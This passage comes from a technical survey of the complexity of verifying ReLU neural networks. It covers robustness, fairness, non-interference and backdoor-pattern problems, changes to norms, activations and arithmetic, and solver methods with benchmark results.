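| M-of-N | the premise is that at least, exactly or at most r of t listed conditions hold |
| Monotonicity | if Ax ≤ Ay for a given matrix A and x is in class i, then y is in class i |

Checking a rule is coNP-complete for each of the three kinds, non-interference, monotonicity and fairness. The certificate for a violation needs the activation pattern and one bit for each inequality in the rule, which records whether the violating input satisfies that inequality. Monotonicity rules need two copies of the network.

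A variant, the total monotonicity rule, requires N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ whenever Ax ≤ Ay. The choice of A makes this rule quite general. For example, two rows of A can force xₚ = yₚ by requiring xₚ ≤ yₚ and −xₚ ≤ −yₚ. If A forces x and y to agree on all inputs but one, and another row orders the last, the rule expresses monotonicity in that input. If A only forces them to agree on the public inputs, the rule expresses non-interference for output i, because the condition is then symmetric in x and y, so the inequality between the outputs must hold in both directions.

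Wurm also considers sets of rules without a given network. A set is consistent if some network obeys all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for every input. Every constant function obeys all monotonicity rules, so a set of these is always consistent and never exhaustive. For the other kinds of rules, deciding either property is coNP-hard. For instance, the rules "the output is always 0" and "the output is 1 at every satisfying assignment of a given formula" are consistent exactly if the formula is unsatisfiable.

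Wurm proves that if a finite set of rules of the first three kinds is consistent and exhaustive, the network is constant. A short counting argument also shows this. With k rules there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false premises, and each combination allows at most one output. The network therefore takes finitely many values, and a continuous function that does so on the whole input space must be constant. The class a classifier assigns can change discontinuously, so rules can still determine the class completely.

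### Counting quantifiers

The properties so far all have the form "for all inputs …" with no further quantifier, which places them in coNP by a theorem of Sontag (*Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy*, 1985). The theorem covers sentences about real numbers built from linear inequalities with rational coefficients, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and k alternating blocks of quantifiers. For each fixed k, deciding whether such a sentence is true is Σₖᴾ-complete if the first block is "there exists" and Πₖᴾ-complete if it is "for all". These two classes form level k of the polynomial hierarchy, and for k = 1 they are NP and coNP.

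A hierarchy defined with finite strings also applies to statements about real numbers if their only operations are addition and order. *Computing over the reals with addition and order* (Cucker and Koiran, 1994) shows that quantifying over real numbers is then equivalent to quantifying over 0 and 1.

To apply the theorem to networks, Wurm describes each ReLU node by joining the earlier constraints for an active and an inactive node with "or". Joining these descriptions with "and" gives a formula G(x, y) of length linear in the size of the network, where y stands for the node values. Then "every input x has property Φ" becomes "for all x and y, if G(x, y) then Φ(x, y)", and "some input has property Φ" becomes "there are x and y with G(x, y) and Φ(x, y)". The node values are always quantified in the same block as the input that determines them, so the network adds no quantifier alternation.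 As before, this requires constant weights.

The lemma gives only an upper bound, so every hardness claim needs its own proof. For example, non-interference with one hidden layer begins with "for all" but is in P, contrary to Wurm's statement that a property lies at the level of its quantifiers "and nowhere else".

### Problems at the second level

Some natural questions about networks do alternate quantifiers. Wurm's paper includes three:

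- **Backdoor:** is there a pattern of values for certain inputs that puts every input carrying it in class j?
- **Universal vulnerability:** does every input in a given region have a perturbation of size at most ε that changes its class?
- **Two populations:** does every input in a region A₁ have a partner in a region A₂ whose output is within δ, and vice versa?

By the lemma, the backdoor problem is in Σ₂ᴾ and the other two are in Π₂ᴾ. Wurm proves that the backdoor problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the pattern's values come from a finite alphabet such as {0, 1}, but leaves hardness open for patterns of real numbers and for the other two problems.

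The obstacle is the value 1/2, at which the network M treats a variable as neither true nor false. For example, consider the clauses "u or v" and "not-u or not-v". For each truth value of u, some v satisfies both clauses. But at u = 1/2 both literals of u are 0, so M is at most 1 for every v. A statement can therefore hold for both truth values of u without holding for every real u.

An additional term closes this gap. Let u stand for the variables in the outer quantifier and v for those in the inner one. First make the literal values of u steeper, so that they are exactly 0 or 1 unless uₐ lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Let β be a function that is 1 between 1/4 and 3/4, falls to 0 at 1/8 and 7/8, and stays 0 beyond. Four ReLU nodes can compute it. Now let

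H(u, v) = min(n, M(u, v) + n·Σₐ β(uₐ)).

If some uₐ lies between 1/4 and 3/4, H is n for every v. Otherwise u rounds to a truth assignment, and H reaches n for some v if the formula can still be satisfied with u fixed to that assignment. If it can't, H is at most n − 1 for every v as long as each uₐ is within 1/8 of 0 or 1. The sentence "for every assignment to u, some assignment to v satisfies the formula" is therefore true exactly if, for every real u, there is some v for which H(u, v) reaches n. Deciding such sentences is Π₂ᴾ-complete, and reductions using H show that all three problems are Π₂ᴾ-hard.

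For backdoors, the reduction uses the outputs H and n − 1/2, with u as the pattern. A real-valued pattern that puts every input in the second class exists if and only if the sentence is false, so the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

For universal vulnerability under d∞, let each uₐ range from 0 to 8, fix every v-coordinate at 1/2 and add an input q fixed at 0. The outputs are n − 1/2 and min(H(u/8, v), 2nq), so the first output is larger throughout the region. A perturbation of size 1/2 can raise q to 1/2 and move v anywhere in the unit cube, but it moves u/8 by at most 1/16. Every input is therefore vulnerable if and only if the sentence is true. This construction supplies the missing step in Wurm's remark that certifying a network as vulnerable everywhere is harder than certifying robustness at one input, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its first level.

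For two populations, let an attribute s be 0 in A₁ and 1 in A₂. In both regions u and v range over unit cubes and another input r ranges from 0 to n. The network outputs u together with

min(r, H(u, v) + n·(1 − s)).

The first population produces every pair (u, r), while the second produces only those where r is at most the maximum of H(u, v) over v. If the sentence is true, the two sets of outputs are equal. If it is false, some output of the first population is at least 1/8 away from every output of the second. The problem is therefore Π₂ᴾ-complete, for example with δ = 1/16.

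This reduction needs many outputs. If the network has a single output, such as a risk score, the problem is easier than one would expect from its quantifiers. A region defined by linear inequalities is convex, so the outputs of each population form an interval. It is then enough to check that the two intervals' minima differ by at most δ and that their maxima do as well. Binary search finds each minimum and maximum with polynomially many reachability questions.

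### How strict should non-interference be?

Wurm calls exact non-interference "too brittle" for trained models, arguing that a network will fail it whenever the secret correlates with anything in the training data, "typically by a margin far too small to matter".

There is good evidence that trained networks fail. In the example that computes p, the cancellations depend on nodes with exactly the same hyperplane, and a small change to one weight would destroy those cancellations. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Biswas and Rajan that tested whether sensitive attributes could change the class assigned by 25 classifiers. The verifier found violations in 19 and was inconclusive on the other six.

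But the margins are often not small. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, examined 20 networks trained on census and bank marketing data. They counted a violation only if changing the protected attributes alone moved the predicted score by more than 0.05. Their tool, HyFair, found violations in 18 networks. They describe the other two as certified, although their results list violations that an older tool, Fairify, found in both. In one census network, the scores for a single combination of the other attributes fell into an average of almost 19 clusters over ten runs. At a cluster width of 0.05, these clusters cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. These are worst cases, and the results do not measure how often real applicants would encounter them.

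Networks can also satisfy non-interference exactly. They do so trivially if they never receive the sensitive attribute, as Boetius and Leue note for a similar fairness condition, but withholding the attribute is known to be insufficient for real-world fairness. Zhang and Sun list six networks that Fairify verified as exactly fair, with accuracies from 55.6% to 75.55%. They also propose a training method to preserve fairness, but their proof relies on expected updates and a linear approximation, so it does not guarantee exact equality after training.

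When a network does need the secret input, a tolerance is more useful than equality. Wurm proposes the two-population comparison as the metric version of non-interference and concludes that the useful property is one quantifier alternation harder than the exact one. But this comparison can miss an obvious leak. Let

N(x, s) = max(0, x − s) + max(0, s − x) = |x − s|,

with x between 0 and 1 and s equal to 0 or 1. Both populations produce all outputs from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly even for δ = 0. But at x = 0 the output is s itself.

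A more direct version keeps the public inputs the same on both sides:

d(N(p, s), N(p, s′)) ≤ δ for all p, s and s′.

This condition has a single "for all" block, so it is in coNP for d₁ and d∞. It is also coNP-hard, which follows from using the network g with no public inputs and δ = 1/2. Exact non-interference implies this condition, which implies the two-population condition if both populations allow the same public inputs. Wurm asks whether any meaningful specification between exact non-interference and the two-population condition stays at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, and this one does. HyFair checks it with two copies of the network, and *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses a similar "dual network" to search for unfair pairs.

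For networks with one hidden layer, exact non-interference is in P, but non-interference with a tolerance δ > 0 is coNP-complete, because the special case without public inputs is global robustness with ε = ∞.

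## Other norms, activations and arithmetic

The membership proofs so far need linear constraints, so that the search for a violation is a linear program once the certificate fixes the activation patterns. The constraints are linear if distances are d₁ or d∞, nodes compute piecewise linear functions, arithmetic is exact and weights are known constants. Changing these assumptions one at a time moves some problems out of coNP, but it affects global robustness less than reachability.

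### Euclidean distance and other p-norms

Hardness holds for every distance d_p with p ≥ 1. The 3-SAT network M has a single output, so every d_p between outputs equals |M(x) − M(x̄)|. The centre of the cube and a corner are at most k/2 apart under any d_p, where k is the number of variables. The reduction with δ = n − 1/2 therefore works for every p if ε ≥ k/2. For the local problems, Wurm adds layers that map the d_p ball around x̄ onto a smaller d₁ ball.

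Membership in coNP is harder to prove. Wurm's 2024 paper proves it only for d₁ and d∞, and suggests that for other values of p the problem crosses the "presumably large gap" between NP and ∃ℝ. Wurm's 2026 paper shows that this need not happen, by proving that a privacy problem is coNP-complete for d_p whenever p is a fixed positive integer. The problem is to decide whether all permitted inputs with outputs in a given region lie within δ of each other. If they do, seeing such an output nearly reveals the input.

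For two guessed activation patterns, the pairs (x, x′) that satisfy the linear constraints form a polyhedron. The only nonlinear condition is

|x₁ − x′₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − x′_d|ᵖ > δᵖ.

The left side is a convex function, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of a bounded polyhedron is a weighted average of its vertices, so the function attains its maximum at a vertex. On an unbounded polyhedron, the function either attains its maximum at a vertex or grows without limit along some ray. If the polyhedron contains whole lines, it has no vertices, but we can first remove the directions in which the function is constant. Vertices and ray directions solve systems of linear equations, so they have polynomial length and can be part of the certificate.

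The argument also applies to global robustness with ε = ∞. For a given pair of activation patterns, N(x) − N(x̄) is affine in (x, x̄), so the p-th power of its p-norm is convex. If the difference changes along a ray, its norm grows without limit and no δ is large enough. Otherwise the norm reaches its maximum at a vertex. Global robustness with ε = ∞ is therefore coNP-complete for every fixed positive integer p. The argument also works for finite ε if the input distance is d₁ or d∞ and only the output distance is d_p, because the input condition then adds only linear inequalities.

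For example, let c(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) and N(x) = (c(x), c(x − 1)). As x rises from 0 to 2, the output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ x̄ ≤ 2, the squared Euclidean distance between the outputs is (1 − x)² + (x̄ − 1)². Its maximum on this square is 2, at the corner x = 0, x̄ = 2, so δ = √2 is the smallest bound for ε = ∞. With ε = 1, the condition x̄ − x ≤ 1 reduces the square to a triangle. The squared distances at its corners are 1, 0 and 1, and the smallest δ is 1.

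If p is not an integer, the verifier has to compare a sum of roots with a given number, and nobody knows how to do this in polynomial time. Wurm leaves this case open.

The vertex argument also fails if ε is finite and the input distance is d₂, because a Euclidean ball is not a polyhedron. For example, the network max(0, x₁ + x₂) with ε = 1 has a largest output difference of √2. To reach it, the inputs must differ by (1/√2, 1/√2), which lies on the unit circle and is not a vertex.

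For a network with one output, we can avoid this problem by minimising the squared distance between x and x̄ under the linear constraint N(x) − N(x̄) ≥ δ, instead of maximising the output difference within distance ε. In the example, the minimum is δ²/2, for the move (δ/2, δ/2), so robustness fails exactly if δ²/2 < 1. In general, this is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 how to solve such programs in polynomial time. A pair of patterns yields a violation if the minimum is below ε² and some output difference for that pair exceeds δ, which a linear program can check. Input pairs at distance exactly ε need no separate treatment because N is continuous.

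Global robustness with one output is therefore also coNP-complete for d₂ and every finite ε > 0, if ε and δ are part of the instance. The same exchange works for local classification robustness with any number of outputs, because its output condition is linear. It does not cover global robustness with several outputs if d₂ measures both input and output distances, because the output condition is then also quadratic.

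### Polynomial activations

Replacing the ReLU with a nonlinear polynomial changes the class of reachability. Wurm's 2023 paper proves that the problem is then ∃ℝ-complete. With squaring nodes, for instance, the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

turns three node values into a product, and sums of products can express any system of polynomial equations. Cubing nodes are just as powerful, because (x + 1)³ − (x − 1)³ = 6x² + 2.

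Short certificates are no longer guaranteed. The network N(x) = x² outputs 2 only at the irrational inputs ±√2. A chain of k squaring nodes turns the input 2 into 2^(2ᵏ), which has more than 2ᵏ binary digits, so writing down an output can take exponential time.

Global robustness over the whole input space, however, becomes nearly trivial if all hidden nodes apply polynomials, because N is then itself a polynomial. Suppose N is globally robust for some finite ε > 0 and δ. Then for every shift h of length at most ε, the polynomial N(x + h) − N(x) is bounded and therefore constant in x, so N must be affine. For ε = ∞, N must be constant.

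N is constant exactly when the polynomial N(x) − N(0) is identically 0. A randomised algorithm can test this in polynomial time, with a small probability of error, by evaluating the network at random integers modulo a random prime. A similar test decides whether N is affine. For finite ε one must still compare the coefficients of the affine function with δ, which may be difficult because they can have exponentially many digits. These tests do not help if the inputs range only over a bounded box, because every polynomial is bounded there.

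The same test decides non-interference, since N(p, s) − N(p, s′) is also a polynomial. A remark in Wurm's 2026 paper transfers hardness from reachability to non-interference for activations that allow a suitable indicator network, meaning one that is 0 everywhere exactly when the original instance has no solution. Because of the test, polynomial activations cannot allow such networks unless every problem in ∃ℝ has a fast randomised algorithm.

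### Sigmoids and the exponential function

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth and level off on both sides. Wurm proves that reachability is ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function and several sigmoidal activations. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) accordingly lists the problem as one whose complexity depends on the activation. But for sigmoids there is no matching upper bound, and it is unknown whether any algorithm solves the exact problem.

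In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic activation ln(1 + max(0, x)) if and only if the answer is yes.

In one direction, the exponential function can describe every sigmoid node, because y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is equivalent to y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. In the other direction, the logarithmic activation can express products. It maps x − 1 to ln x for x ≥ 1, so for x, y, z ≥ 1 the equation xy = z becomes the linear condition ln x + ln y = ln z between three node values.

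*Verisig* (2018) notes that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture in number theory concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The decidability of training, where the weights are the unknowns, depends on the same question. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with sigmoids is decidable if and only if the truth of existential statements with exponentials is decidable, and that training with sine activations is undecidable.

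### Allowing a tolerance

These difficulties come from demanding an exact answer. Bournez and colleagues study a version of reachability with a tolerance δ > 0. The answer must be "yes" if some permitted input has an output within δ of the target region, and "no" if all outputs are more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable for instances between these cases.

This version is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and many other activations, even if no hidden layer has more than six nodes. The theorem covers every continuous non-polynomial activation that has a continuous and nonzero derivative at some point, provided that its values and its Lipschitz constants on bounded intervals are fast to compute.

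To prove membership, the certificate is an input with polynomially many digits. The verifier runs the network with enough precision to keep the total error below δ/4, and accepts if the computed output is within 3δ/2 of the target. In a "yes" case, the computed distance is at most 5δ/4 for some input. In a "no" case, it is above 7δ/4 for every input. To prove hardness, Bournez and colleagues start from ReLU networks with four nodes per layer and use two extra nodes per layer to imitate each ReLU with the new activation, with a total error of at most δ/4.

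Isac and colleagues cite an earlier NP-completeness result for Lipschitz activations with an error tolerance, so membership in NP was not entirely new. The 2026 theorem adds the bound on the width.

A tolerance has the same effect on global robustness over a bounded box. Suppose we only need to distinguish networks whose outputs never differ by more than δ on inputs within ε of each other from networks where some such pair of inputs gives outputs more than 2δ apart. A pair of rounded inputs then certifies a violation, which the verifier checks by running the network on both. This puts the problem in coNP for all the activations above, and also for d₂ with several outputs, which the exact arguments left open.

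### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

Computers do not run networks in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision when the processor rounds down. A network with one hidden node can turn this into a failure of global robustness:

N(x) = max(0, x + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³.

In exact arithmetic N(x) = x for all x ≥ −2⁵³, so inputs within ε have outputs within ε. But double-precision numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart. With rounding down, the computed output is 0 for 0 ≤ x < 2 and 2 at x = 2, so two neighbouring double-precision inputs can have outputs that differ by 2. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding errors in real networks are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs.

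If the number format is part of the problem, an input is a finite string of bits. A pair of inputs can then certify a violation of global robustness, because a verifier can run the network on both with the prescribed rounding. This check doesn't require a linear program, so it works for any distance and any activation that one can evaluate quickly in the format. Global robustness is therefore in coNP as long as the inputs have polynomial length.

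Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, examine when this condition fails. They distinguish networks whose weights are already in the chosen format from networks with rational weights that come with a separate description of the format. They also compare two languages for the input and output conditions. One allows linear inequalities, and the other, bit-vector logic, allows equations between strings of bits with the operations "and", "or" and "not" applied to each position. For reachability they obtain:

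| Network and format | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, floating-point format, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

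PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, including everything in the polynomial hierarchy. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows certificates of exponential length.

PSPACE-completeness depends on the number of bits being written in binary. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a format with a million bits, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the instance and too long to guess in polynomial time. If the weights are already written in that format, each one takes up the full number of bits, so the inputs have polynomial length again.

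The higher complexity comes from combining bit-vector conditions with a network. Bit-vector conditions alone treat each bit position separately, and their satisfiability problem is NP-complete even for exponentially long strings. A network can double a number, which shifts its bits by one place, so the conditions can then relate each bit to its neighbour. This lets an exponentially long string record an exponentially long computation.

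For the upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs from the last bit to the first. For fixed-point addition and multiplication by a weight, it only has to store carries and some rounding information, which fit in polynomial memory. Floating-point addition also requires shifting the smaller number until the exponents agree. If the exponents can be large, the automaton may have to store exponentially many bits, and the exact complexity remains open.

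Henzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved PSPACE-hardness and concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than networks over the real numbers. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the extra difficulty to the richer conditions, since the problem stays NP-complete for linear conditions. Their proof is least convincing for rational weights with a very long format, because it takes the bound on solution length from exact linear programs, although the network rounds its values. This does not affect 32-bit or 64-bit formats, where every input is short anyway.

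### Weights that vary within intervals

Reachability becomes ∃ℝ-complete if the weights may vary within intervals, even for identity nodes, because the constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown values.

A small network shows what this can lead to. Its input is fixed at 1, and it has two uncertain weights, p between 1.6 and 1.65 and q between 0.6 and 0.65. The outputs are p, q and the product pq, and the target region requires

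p − q = 1 and pq = 1.

Substituting p = q + 1 gives q² + q − 1 = 0, so the only solution in the intervals is q = (√5 − 1)/2 and p = (√5 + 1)/2. No rational weights reach the target, so a certificate cannot list the weights as rational numbers.

Wurm's proof combines many such conditions. It starts from the problem of finding numbers between 1/2 and 2 that satisfy a list of equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1, which is ∃ℝ-complete even if each number has to lie in a very short interval. Each number becomes a weight. To express ab = 1, the network uses the same stored weight on two connections. One multiplies the weight by a, and the other outputs the weight itself, which an equation sets equal to b. Convolutional networks also reuse weights across connections. Wurm leaves open what happens if each uncertain weight occurs on only one connection, or if only a single weight is uncertain.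 For ReLU networks, deciding whether the output is safe for all weights in the intervals and all permitted inputs is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of problems in ∃ℝ.

We can show that global robustness of identity networks under d∞ is in coNP when each weight occurs on only one connection. The network computes W(θ)x + c(θ), where θ is the list of uncertain weights, and it is robust if ε·Σₖ |Wᵢₖ(θ)| ≤ δ for every output i. No path through the network uses the same connection twice, so each entry of W(θ) is affine in each weight when the others are fixed. The sum of absolute values is then convex in each weight, so we can move each weight in turn to one end of its interval without decreasing the sum. Any violation therefore has a short certificate, namely a choice of endpoints.

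Global robustness of identity networks with uncertain weights is also coNP-hard. The slope of a one-input network can be the sum of all terms tⱼ·Aⱼᵢ·sᵢ, where A is a known matrix and the weights sᵢ and tⱼ vary between −1 and 1. Finding the largest such slope is a known NP-hard problem, related to finding the largest cut of a graph. As long as no weight occurs twice, uncertain weights thus move the problem from P to coNP-complete, but not to ∀ℝ.

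### Random noise in the weights

The hard networks in this report have carefully chosen weights, so a little random noise might destroy the structure that makes them hard. Smoothed analysis studies this possibility by letting an adversary choose an instance, changing its numbers with random noise, and averaging the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice.

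Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, then rounds them to a fine grid and limits them to the range from −2 to 2. The verifier must decide exactly whether the output stays below a threshold for all inputs in the unit box. If its expected running time were polynomial for every original network, NP would be contained in BPP (the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error), which almost nobody expects. The theorem already holds for σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and networks with one hidden layer, at most three connections into each hidden node and original weights between −1 and 1.

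The 3-SAT network M would not be enough for this proof. Its threshold is only 1/2 away from the relevant outputs however many clauses there are, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem of Håstad, by which it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For a clause whose literals have the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, with ℓ equal to x or 1 − x, the network adds

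(2/3)·Σⱼ max(0, ℓⱼ − 1/2) − max(0, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3).

At a truth assignment this is 1/3 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and no other input in the box gives a larger total than the assignment it rounds to. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 in the other case. The threshold 19m/60 is halfway between them, m/60 ≈ 0.017m from each. The noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, whatever the input, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem with high probability.

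The same network extends the result to global robustness on the unit box. Its minimum output is always −m/6, at the centre, so the largest output difference is m/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most 7m/15 otherwise. With ε = 1/2 under d∞ and δ = 29m/60, the margin is again m/60 on each side. Noise can now shift both outputs of a pair, so σ must be halved to 2⁻¹².

These results average only over the noise, and the original network is still a worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, or that noise never helps a particular verifier.

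## Solvers for global robustness

Exact solvers can decide global robustness for small trained networks, and approximate solvers can bound the output difference for networks with thousands of nodes. Most of these solvers limit both inputs to a bounded box, such as the range of valid pixel values, because their encodings need finite bounds on every node.

### Two copies in one mixed-integer program

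The certificate for a violation contains an activation pattern for each of two copies of the network. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers, leaves the choice of patterns to a solver. Suppose the weighted sum z of a node lies between l < 0 and u > 0 for all inputs in the box. A variable a that must be 0 or 1 represents the node's state, and four inequalities link z to the node's output y:

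y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

For a = 1 they force y = z ≥ 0, and for a = 0 they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the node is stable (it has the same state throughout the box) and needs no binary variable. For the example network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so two copies of the network need four binary variables. If both inputs stay between 0 and 1/2, the first weighted sum never exceeds 0, so its node is stable and two binary variables are enough.

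The program maximises N(x) − N(x̄) for inputs within ε of each other. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. Each unstable node then only has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

which describes a triangle in the (z, y) plane. The optimum of this linear program is an upper bound on the output difference. The solver then considers a = 0 and a = 1 separately for one node, computes a new bound for each case, and discards a case if its bound is no better than a difference it has already found. This procedure is called branch and bound. If it stops early, it still gives a lower and an upper bound.

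### Linking the two copies

The triangles make the bound loose because they constrain each copy separately. At a node with l = −3/2 and u = 3/2, the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 3/4 when z = 0. One copy can therefore output 0 and the other 3/4 even if their inputs are identical, so the bound does not shrink to 0 as ε does.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, add two variables for each node, the difference Δz between its weighted sums in the two copies and the difference Δy between its outputs. A ReLU preserves order and never enlarges a difference, so Δy always lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz lies between −r and r, this gives the linear constraints

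(Δz − r)/2 ≤ Δy ≤ (Δz + r)/2.

The value of r comes from ε and the weights of the earlier layers, so these constraints become tighter as ε shrinks.

Their example has inputs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1, and

N(x) = max(0, max(0, x₁ + x₂/2) − max(0, x₂ − x₁/2)).

The exact largest output difference is 0.2. In the first layer, r = 0.15 for both nodes, so Δy₁ − Δy₂ is at most (Δz₁ − Δz₂)/2 + 0.15. Δz₁ − Δz₂ equals 1.5 times the change in x₁ minus 0.5 times the change in x₂. This is at most 0.2, so Δy₁ − Δy₂ is at most 0.25. The output node has r = 0.3, so the final bound on the output difference is (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275.

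Without the links, the relaxation gives about 1.34. Wang and colleagues report a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this case, which cannot be right because their relaxation also bounds each output between 0 and 1.44.

The full method solves a small program for each node, covering only two or three layers at a time, and keeps binary variables for some of the nodes. In 2022 it gave the following results for networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, with two hidden layers and ε = 0.001:

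| Hidden nodes | Reluplex | Two-copy MILP | Linked copies | Exact δ | Certified δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

Where the exact value is available, the certified bound is 13% to 40% too high. The method also produced bounds for three networks for MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image; the largest network had 5,824 hidden nodes. For ε = 2/255, the computations took 3.3 to 4.8 hours, and the certified bounds were 1.7 to 2.9 times the largest difference found by an attack on the data set. The true value lies between the two. The same group later replaced the MILP solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor,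 which reduced the time to under three hours and narrowed the gap by 9% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated car that estimates its distance to the car ahead from camera images. The controller is safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The certified output change for ε = 2/255 is 0.0568, and the network's own largest error on their data set is 0.0730. Together they add up to 0.1298. The network's own error could be larger on other images, so this sum does not guarantee safety.

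### Branching on differences

RaVeN, a 2024 tool, uses similar constraints on differences but does not branch, so it often fails to prove a property that holds. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds branching with a tool called SABRE. SABRE branches on the sign of Δz, considering Δz ≥ 0 and Δz ≤ 0 separately, whereas earlier tools branch on the state of a node in one copy of the network. When Δz ≥ 0, the constraints become 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δz, which are the tightest possible constraints on the two differences alone.

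SABRE chooses the next node to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound. It computes this estimate from the dual of the linear program, a second linear program whose solutions bound the optimal value of the first. The estimate is fast to compute because the dual's objective here is a sum of terms for individual nodes.

SABRE can fail even with unlimited time. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, x) is 0 everywhere, but if x may be positive or negative, the constraints after every split still allow one node's output to rise by ε while the other's stays the same.

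The evaluation used 817 instances with networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), MNIST, the CIFAR-10 image data set and German traffic signs (GTSRB). ACAS Xu has 5 inputs, MNIST 784 and CIFAR-10 3,072. SABRE runs RaVeN first, so its total includes the instances that RaVeN solves:

| Network | Nodes | Instances | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Solved by SABRE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
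| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 109 | 47% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 85 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 50 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 min to 2 h | 10 | 33 | 21% |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30 min to 2 h | 9 | 42 | 36% |

In total, SABRE solved 319 instances, or 39%. Branching added 204 of these. Two variants that branch on the state of single nodes added 93 and 98, and branching on randomly chosen differences added 116. On CIFAR-10, however, the single-node variants did better overall. For ε = 1/256, they each added 16 instances while SABRE's branching added 5, but for ε = 3/256, they each added 4 while SABRE's added 8. Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small ε already keeps the differences small, so splitting on their signs achieves less.

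The image benchmarks test "global" robustness only within a box around one seed image. Both inputs must lie in this box, and each pixel may differ from the seed by at most 2/256 to 12/256. The results therefore provide little evidence about images far from the seed. The ACAS Xu instances cover the larger operating regions from the original benchmark.

### Using a general verifier

A tool for interval verification can also check global properties if one adds suitable layers before and after the two copies of the network. Boetius and Leue describe such properties as hyperproperties, which relate several runs of the same network. They add two small hand-built networks. The input network maps each point of a box to a tuple of inputs for the copies. The satisfaction network receives these inputs and the corresponding outputs, and its value is at least 0 if and only if the property holds for them.

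For global robustness, the box contains an input x and a perturbation τ whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. The input network outputs x and x̄, where x̄ is x + τ with each coordinate clipped to the valid range. The satisfaction network computes δ − d∞(N(x), N(x̄)). Replacing δ with L·d∞(x, x̄) and allowing arbitrary pairs of inputs gives the Lipschitz condition. The verifier α,β-CROWN accepts networks with this structure, but Boetius and Leue report no experiments. Their construction also does not include information about which nodes correspond to each other, so they still see a need for specialised methods such as linked copies.

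### Confidence thresholds for classifiers

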